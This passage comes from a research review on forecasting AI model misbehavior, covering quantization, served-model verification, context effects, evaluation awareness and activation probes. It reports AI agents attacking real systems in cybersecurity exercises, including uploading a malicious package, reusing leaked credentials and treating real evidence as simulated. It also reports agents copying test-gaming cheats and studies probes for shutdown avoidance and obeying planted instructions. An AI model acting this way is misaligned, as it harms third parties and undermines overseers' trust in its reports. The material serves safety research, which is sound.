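In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found much larger changes that quality checks would have missed. In ten of 51 combinations of model and format, text quality held roughly steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. Seven of the ten came from GPTQ or a similar method called AWQ, and the other three from 2-bit and 3-bit formats. As in Kaya's tests, Q4_K_M did comparatively little harm.

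Copies with 8 bits per weight look much more reliable. Kaya found that most of their replies were worded differently from the original's and that 3% to 10% of individual verdicts changed, but the changes in verdict roughly canceled out. An 8-bit copy should therefore be good enough to forecast a rate, but not to predict a particular reply. Both studies used models with at most about 7 billion weights, and larger models might be more robust.

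### Reasoning effort

Many services now have a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. This setting could matter more than temperature, even though it isn't strictly a sampling setting, because it changes the text from which the model produces its action. Longer reasoning could lead a model to detect a problem with a request, or to justify granting a request it would otherwise refuse.

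There is little direct evidence on how this setting affects misconduct. The closest is *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which prompted small models with examples of reasoning that cut corners, such as departing from the instructions. Misalignment in Qwen3-4B reportedly rose by 13.7% with these examples and by 9.0% with control examples. Six of eight models showed the effect for this kind of shortcut, but OLMo2-1B showed the opposite. The study tested how models reason, not how much, so it gives no basis for predicting what happens when a customer changes the setting from "high" to "low". A forecaster should test the level that the product will use.

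### Checking that the served model is the disclosed one

Disclosed settings matter only if the service runs the model it is supposed to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites two failures. Some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of tool calling. For weeks, a bug in Anthropic's service kept the most likely tokens from being drawn, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

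An outsider who has the weights of the advertised model can look for a substitute using only the text that the service returns. The difficulty is that honest providers also run the same model differently. They choose their own temperatures, add system prompts, or apply penalties that discourage the model from repeating itself, often without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test that allows for this. For each reply, it computes

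z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise measures how improbable the reply is under the advertised model. The test picks the one temperature that brings the replies' z scores closest to zero on average, which absorbs most of the effect of a provider's settings. Then it counts replies with a z above 3. A provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model will tend to have too many of these. To decide how many is too many, the tester runs the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

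The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 apparently honest services. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for some of 200 ordinary requests.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
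| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are the same model served by two companies, so whether the test detects a model can depend on how a company serves it. When the version from the developer's platform answered 10% of the requests, doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help the test detect it. The test costs less than $0.16 in API charges for 200 requests.

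Older tests did worse under these conditions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from the service against many from a local copy of the model, and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. When *API-TAIL* calibrated this test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, the test never detected a 10% substitution. In the original paper's experiments, neither this test nor two alternatives could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. If Kaya's results carry over to those models, missing an 8-bit copy would make a forecast of behavior rates only slightly less accurate.

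Token probabilities reveal more than text does about how a model is being served. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that they can expose even quantization or a minor version change, provided the tester has a reference copy of the model and the service returns the probabilities. Many services don't return them. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models don't support them.

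A provider that cooperates can make checking much easier by sharing its random seed. Many serving programs draw a token by adding random noise gᵢ to each score and choosing the token with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The seed fixes the sampling noise, so a verifier with the weights, settings and seed can work out which token the service should have produced at each step. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and that the rest usually involved a choice among two or three candidates. Their method measures how far the service's token falls short of the expected one and averages this over many tokens. It identified 4-bit copies of the model almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, and for one model the method was poor at distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the provider and verifier used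 different chips.

Karvonen and colleagues also had the provider send a compressed record of the model's activations, which exposed 4-bit copies after only two tokens. But such a record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run the model on text from any source to produce matching activations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes secure hardware as the strongest option. A protected part of the chip certifies which code and weights are running, but someone still has to verify that those are the disclosed ones.

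Apart from secure hardware, most of these methods require a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for the strongest models. An evaluator could save a closed model's answers during testing and compare them with later ones. Statistical tests can compare the two sets, but the one *API-TAIL* tried also failed to detect a 10% substitution. Seed-based checking of a closed model would need a regulator or auditor with access to the weights.

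### What users could see and set in 2026

Leading developers have taken much of the control over sampling away from users. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service AWS, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and 0.99 as the only permitted top-p. Reasoning is always on, and users can choose from five effort levels, from "low" to "max", with "high" as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five levels. According to a developer's post in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings.

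A fixed temperature gives a forecaster one less variable to consider. It also means a hospital can't lower the temperature to make rare behavior rarer, and a tester can't use greedy decoding to find a model's most likely answer. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the service rejects requests in which the user writes the start of the model's reply, so outsiders also can't repeat Kaya's first experiment on these models.

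The settings in a request may also differ from those that took effect. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Until June 22, 2026, it also ignored its main reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used that setting to compare effort levels may have run the model at the same level each time. Even an accurate record of the starting effort level may not apply to the whole run, because OpenAI lets developers change the level during a conversation with GPT-6 Astra.

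When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an app's developer can have the request sent to another model. To forecast what the app will do with a borderline request, an outsider needs to know whether the developer has set up a fallback and which model it is.

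## Context: the input that the forecaster often does not have

Once a company has fixed the weights, the system prompt and the serving conditions, runs differ because of chance and the rest of the context. In a chat, the rest is mostly what the user types. In agentic work, most of it doesn't exist when the run starts, because the harness adds files, error messages, web pages and notes from other agents as the agent works, along with the model's own earlier text. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on, or change, things outside the conversation. A developer can therefore disclose only the start of such a context in advance.

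A forecaster without the context has to average over the contexts that might arise. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a if some event has happened earlier in the run and at rate b if it hasn't, and the event happens in a share q of runs. The overall rate is

qa + (1 − q)b

In one of the experiments described below, a was 94% and b was 4%. With those values, the overall rate is 13% if the event happens in 10% of runs and 49% if it happens in 50%. A forecaster who knew a and b exactly but not q could therefore misjudge the overall rate badly, and q depends largely on the tools, users and other agents that the model will meet.

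### How an early difference grows

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed study of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company. The model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected.

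In one run, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. By action 30, it had found credentials that gave it internet access. By action 69, it planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, under the name of a package that someone at the fictional company was due to install. At action 81, it noted that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, and then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It spent most of the next 1,300 actions trying to get past the site's registration checks, and interpreted what it found as part of the simulation. When it finally published the package, 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

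The early conclusion stayed in the context and affected how the model read everything after it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled new evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may exist because nobody asked the model to judge the evidence during the run. But Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

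The position of a piece of text in the context affects what the model does, as well as its content. Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. A forecaster who knew that the context contained the reminder, but not where, could misjudge the model's chance of stopping by 50 percentage points.

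Different models also responded to different facts. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, it accessed that company's system 69% of the time, and 67% when Anthropic added a domain registration record showing a business that had existed for years. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When Mythos 5 was given evidence that the internet was real, it wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays at one decision point, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict what a model will conclude from its context and still be wrong about what it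 does.

Two of the incidents began with accidents that no artifact of the model could have revealed. In one, the target machine shut itself down after 24 hours, and the model looked for it elsewhere. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it a conflicting network address, then found that the command for abandoning the task didn't work.

A single transcript can also mislead about how a model usually acts. The internal research model whose target had shut down eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped attacking it, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. These replays are imperfect evidence because another model simulated the tool results and each replay started from a context that already contained misbehavior.

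### Cheating that spreads between agents

The work of other agents can change a model's behavior just as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to get past the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. In most experiments, an automatic label on each entry showed whether the code had passed the visible tests and been accepted.

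Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, compared with 33% in the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't see it. The sentence doesn't mention cheating, and someone reading the prompt could easily take it for a routine detail.

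A teammate's example had a larger effect. The table gives the main comparisons, all for the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Share cheating | Comparison | Share cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| Cheat labeled as accepted | 96% | Same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | New problem, after an empty record | 32% |
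| Honest agent's warning, cheat accepted | 82% | Same warning, cheat unlabeled | 20% |
| Network agent with a cheating neighbor | 44% | Network agent with none | 2% |

Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and that even a rejected one shows the agent code that passes a test it can't pass honestly.

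The last row comes from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A forecaster who knew the model, the instructions and the shape of the network would still have needed to know the problem. The 44% and 2% also isolate the effect of exposure less well than the team experiments do, because after the first round the agents' own choices determined who had a cheating neighbor.

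The effect also depended on the model. When Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

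The results show that evaluating agents alone can greatly underestimate how often the same agents will cheat in a team, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. The results don't show how often such cascades start in real use, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Disclosing a summary instead of the record

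The full context of a long run can be enormous, so a developer might prefer to disclose a summary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether a model treats a summary like the record it replaces. Their task was to estimate how often a coin lands heads. An ideal observer with no initial opinion who has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

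(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The estimated chance of heads is 50% after 32 heads in 64 tosses, and also after 4 heads in 8. If 16 more tosses produce only 4 heads, the first estimate falls to 45%, and the second falls further, to 35%, because it was based on less evidence. Li and colleagues define the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is equivalent to. For an ideal observer, a list of 64 outcomes and a sentence giving the totals have the same weight, 64.

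They compared the list and the summary in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In the six they could study most closely, they picked cases in which both led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far. In Qwen3-32B, the two estimates moved about equally far, but not when the question was worded differently. Across all nine models, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations when given as a list and 9 to 151 when given as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

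Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of evidence and estimate it afresh from the text each time they answer. Consistent with this, three of the models gave the list and the summary each a weight of 58 to 67 when they reasoned in writing before answering, because they wrote out the totals and worked from those. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave each form a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Estimating a coin's bias is much simpler than most agentic work, so these ratios probably won't carry over, but it would be surprising if summaries were more faithful in messier tasks.

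A forecaster could therefore run the model on a summary, confirm that it gives the same answer as the original run, and still mispredict how it will react to the next piece of news. A constant correction would not help, because the error goes in both directions. In Vaid's experiments, a forecaster who had only an agent's notes would also have missed most of its tendency to cheat. Agents that still had the whole earlier conversation in context cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

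If the model works from a summary, the forecaster needs that exact summary, and the full record could mislead them. Harnesses condense long contexts, and in the Mythos 5 run the model's willingness to acknowledge real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40% after the second condensation. A summary can also be out of date. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes decisions in a single pass, with a log and a one-line summary that left out the latest update. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, even though the log contradicted it.

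A summary may still be the better choice when space is limited. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) found that, with equal limits on storage and reading, compact notes preserved both the old and new versions of a fact in 7 of 36 histories, compared with 2 for raw text. Both numbers are low, so a forecaster should ask for the complete record where possible.

### When the context looks like a test

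Forecasters who can't get real contexts usually write their own, and models can often tell that these are artificial. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of standard evaluations as tests, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often simple, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file named "solution.py".

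A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced alignment test results. It can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about OpenAI's models from the time of o3, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model.

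Counts of such remarks are a rough measure, however. According to notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it.

In the incidents Anthropic studied, Mythos 5 and the internal research model used the belief that everything was simulated to justify attacks on real systems. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake.

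The model was right that it was in a simulation, which makes these rates hard to use as a forecast of real use. They could be too high, because a model that correctly saw its surroundings as real might have stopped. But the original incidents show that a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation, and Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulated environments may bias its models toward this mistake. A forecaster would need to know how often models make this mistake in real contexts, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions in its exercise, such as an impossible task, occur in deployment.

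Anthropic's earlier tests had not prepared it for the incidents either, because none had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

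### Replaying real conversations before release

Evaluators can have a new model write the next reply in real conversations, which avoids most of the cues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, using a random sample of conversations and another model to grade the replies. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in these replays at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Three of the group had described an early version of the method at OpenAI in December 2025.

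The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
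| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools (first row), which had more than tripled, and the replays predicted the new rate almost exactly. It did worst on the last two rows, where it predicted large falls in behaviors that became more common.

Replays also gave better predictions than OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from conversations that had previously led models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual prompts did so in seven. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehavior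 are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would get much of the ordering right.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. If the test environment had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. People's messages to the old model were therefore a good substitute for their messages to the new one, and the larger errors came from the test environment.

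Williams and colleagues had another model imitate an agent's tools. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's own employees and gave the imitator the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of these resources. Few outsiders could assemble the runs and supporting data that this method used.

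The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March 2026 and a revised set in April, after improving the method but before looking at the outcomes, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance. Replaying conversations is also a form of sampling, so a million replays will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

### Privacy and access

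Conversations can contain medical, financial and family details, so developers usually can't share them with outsiders. Even OpenAI's internal study used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and published only overall rates. For the ChatGPT forecasts, they left out temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and use through the API. Those exclusions protect people but remove much of the work in which agents act on a company's files and systems.

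Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. The forecast rates of misbehavior were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but often not to tell whether a new model is better than the last. For six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so the data contain little that resembles a long run with tools.

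Another option is to let a few outsiders see the private material under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts related to the incidents, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript. People with access to the records can still miss important ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the fourth incident, which it found only while collecting material for METR.

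A developer can also keep the conversations private, run the replays itself, and publish its forecasts before release and the measured rates afterward. Outsiders could then see how accurate the forecasts were, but they would have to trust the developer's choice of conversations and the model that graded the replies.

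## Activations: forecasting from the model's internal state

A forecaster who has the full context must still work out how the model will respond to it. The activations are a step closer to the response, and they can contain the relevant information in a form that a very simple program can use.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations. Suppose a forecaster wants to know in advance whether a model will give in to a user who is wrong. The forecaster collects a few hundred prompts of this kind, runs the model on each one several times, and counts how often it gives in. The forecaster also records the activation at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the prompt, when the model has read everything but written nothing. The probe's forecast is

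q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, w is an equally long list of weights, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe usually means choosing w and b to minimize the average of

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

over the training prompts, where p is the share of runs in which the model gave in. If w·h + b comes to 0.85 for a new prompt, the forecast is 70%.

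The forecaster then has to test the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it, because with thousands of weights and only a few hundred prompts, some combination of weights will nearly always fit the training data by chance. A probe that passes the test needs very little compute to use, just one pass over the prompt and one weighted sum.

Probes can predict many features of an answer before the model writes it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used activations from the prompt to predict the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, the choice of characters in a story and the option the model would pick at the end of a multiple-choice answer. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can also read from a model's activations how much output remains. *No Answer Needed* used probes on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters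 to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. The probes were fitted to trivia questions but also worked on other kinds of factual question. They did better than methods that don't use activations, and better than the model's stated confidence.

### Predicting behavior partway through a run

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, applied probes to behavior that matters more for safety. They studied six behaviors in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B). Multiple-choice questions tested whether the model would prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, try to avoid being shut down, or put money ahead of other aims. Open-ended prompts tested whether it would comply with a harmful request, obey an extra instruction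 planted in its input, or side with a user whom people on an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong.

They first ran each model ten times on each prompt. Depending on the model and behavior, 23% to 88% of prompts had mixed outcomes, meaning the behavior occurred in some runs but not others. For these prompts, the outcome depends on what the model happens to write in its reasoning.

Kortukov and colleagues measured how the probability changes during a run by cutting each run after every sentence and having the model finish it from there at least ten times. Small differences in wording sometimes had large effects. In two runs on the same harmful request, the DeepSeek model had a 70% chance of complying after a first sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance after one that began "Alright, so I need to".

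This procedure gave them a measured behavior rate for every sentence. They recorded an activation from a middle layer at the end of each sentence and fitted a linear probe to predict the rate from it. For each behavior, they fitted the probe on 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others. The probes predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. Their probability estimates were typically off by 20 to 30 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 10 to 20 points on the free answers. A small neural network did only slightly better than the linear probe.

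Part of this error is noise in the labels, because a rate measured from ten completions differs from a true rate of 50% by about 12 points on average. But the accuracy figures look better than they are when one outcome dominates. QwQ-32B, for example, obeyed the planted instruction in 86% of ordinary runs.

In every combination, the probes had smaller errors than a forecaster who always gives the average rate. But Kortukov and colleagues compared them only with that forecaster and with random guessing. Someone reading the reasoning up to the same sentence might have predicted just as accurately. If so, the activations would have added no information beyond the trace.

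For anyone building a probe, the most useful finding is that recognizing a behavior and predicting it are different tasks. A second set of probes was fitted using only activations from the final answers, where the behavior was already present in the text. This is the usual way to build a probe for refusal or sycophancy. These probes did about as well as the first set on the final answers. Early in the reasoning, they were much worse at predicting what the model would do, for all six behaviors, and the gap narrowed only toward the end of the reasoning. A probe fitted to finished refusals apparently learns what a refusal looks like once the model has written it, and the first few sentences of reasoning contain nothing like that. A low score from such a probe therefore means that the behavior has not happened yet, which is weak evidence that it won't happen later.

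Kortukov and colleagues also tested their predictive probes by using them to control the models. At each step, the model wrote ten candidates for the next sentence, and the one with the highest or lowest probe score was kept. If the scores were meaningless, this selection would not have changed the outcomes. Depending on the direction of selection, the DeepSeek model's rate of choosing the smaller, earlier reward rose from 46% to 89% or fell to 5%. The effect was smallest for planted instructions in Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B's rate of obeying them rose only from 86% to 93% or fell to 78%. The method could also damage the answers. When it raised gpt-oss-20b's preference for money from 8% to 25%, 18% of the answers were unusable because they broke the required format.

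### Forecasting the answer's activations from the prompt

A probe has to be fitted separately for each behavior. He and Jiralerspong instead tried to forecast the average of the model's activations over the whole answer. A forecaster who can predict this average can apply any number of probes to it before the model has produced any tokens.

They took 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had Qwen3.5-9B answer each one four times. They then trained several metamodels, which are models that take the activations from the prompt and predict the average activation of the answer. They scored the predictions with

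R² = 1 − Σ‖forecast − actual‖² / Σ‖overall mean − actual‖²

A metamodel that always predicts the overall mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On new prompts from the same source, a linear metamodel scored 0.78 and a small neural network scored 0.87. Without further training, the neural network scored 0.73 on a collection of prompts known to produce odd behavior and 0.68 on an instruction-following test.

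A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so He and Jiralerspong also built metamodels that predict a range of possible answers. The one that judged variation better was good at ranking prompts by how much their answers would vary (a correlation of 0.83), but it overestimated the amount of variation by about half.

To test whether the predicted activations could forecast safety failures, deception or content about self-harm, He and Jiralerspong fitted probes to the activations of real answers and applied them to the predicted ones. The neural network's predictions gave better forecasts than probes that used the prompt's activations directly, although some of the gains were small.

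The most surprising result came when He and Jiralerspong ran the prompts through an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used its activations, instead of the target models' own, to predict the answer activations of two newer models. The table gives the neural network's R² after training on 100,000 prompts.

| Target model | With its own prompt activations | With Qwen2.5's prompt activations |
|---|---|---|
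| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.846 | 0.819 |

Gemma comes from a different company and splits text into tokens differently, but the substitution hurt Gemma's results even less than it hurt Qwen3.5's. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the prompt. If a user asks for a poem about a harbor, the answer's activations will mostly reflect poetry and harbors, and any model that can interpret the request can supply that information.

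He and Jiralerspong still trained each metamodel on the target model's own answers, even when another model's activations replaced the target's. This suggests that outsiders could predict a closed model's behavior without access to its activations. They could run an open model on a set of prompts and fit a probe that predicts the closed model's recorded behavior from the open model's activations.

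The test with another model covered activations, not behavior, so it doesn't yet show that this would work. The variation that the forecast failed to explain grew by 35% for Qwen3.5 and 18% for Gemma. Those losses are small compared with the share of variation that an answer's topic and style probably explain, but they could include what a forecaster wants to know, such as whether this particular model will refuse. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of models suggests that the method would work better for reward hacking, where models resemble each other, than for an airline agent's policy violations, where they don't.

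The result also changes how to interpret a successful probe. The probe could be recognizing the kind of prompt or reasoning that usually leads to a behavior, which another model's activations might show just as well. Its success therefore doesn't establish that it has found the model's intention, which is how Kortukov and colleagues describe their predictive features. Fitting the same probe to a second model's activations would be an easy way to check.

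### Why probes fail on new kinds of input

A probe will use anything in the activations that correlates with the outcome in its training data, even by coincidence. For example, if most of the harmful requests in that data are in English, the probe may partly be detecting English, and it will do worse when the requests are in Turkish.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that still predict behavior after such changes. The researchers predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price falls within a range. Earlier research had found that the model compares the price with the lower and upper limits, then combines the results. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that represents each step.

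Researchers can locate a step in the model's computation by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose the model is asked whether an item's price is between $5 and $10, and the item costs $7 in one run and $12 in the other. If copying a certain part of the activations from the $12 run into the $7 run changes the answer from yes to no, that part probably holds the result of comparing the price with the upper limit. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test shows that the model uses that part to produce the answer.

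Huang and colleagues used these causal features in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they take the part that holds a step from the run on a new question and copy it into runs on k familiar questions that the model answered correctly. The score is

f = (1/k) Σ [answer after copying = answer the method implies]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A low score suggests that the model didn't carry out the step in its usual way on the new question, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

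The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It fits a linear classifier to activations to identify the result of the step, such as "below the upper limit" or "above it", and uses the classifier's confidence in the more likely result as the score. If the new activation lies between the two familiar patterns, or far from both, confidence is low and the method predicts an error.

The researchers tested these methods on familiar questions, then on questions they had altered in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, before and after the change. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt, and the confidence score uses the probabilities of the answer's first tokens.

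| Task and change | Ordinary probe | Model's confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a range, with a different currency sign | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which person a sentence refers to, with names in another language | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text added | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
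| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar questions, the ordinary probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. A new currency sign alone reduced the probe's performance to near chance. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten altered settings, while value probing was less consistent.

Huang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing features that accompany a correct answer from features that produce it. Many parts of the activations predicted correctness on familiar questions, but few still did on altered ones, and most of those affected the answer. If the model solves a new question by its usual method, it has to compute the same steps even when the currency sign is different. Features that only happened to accompany success need not persist.

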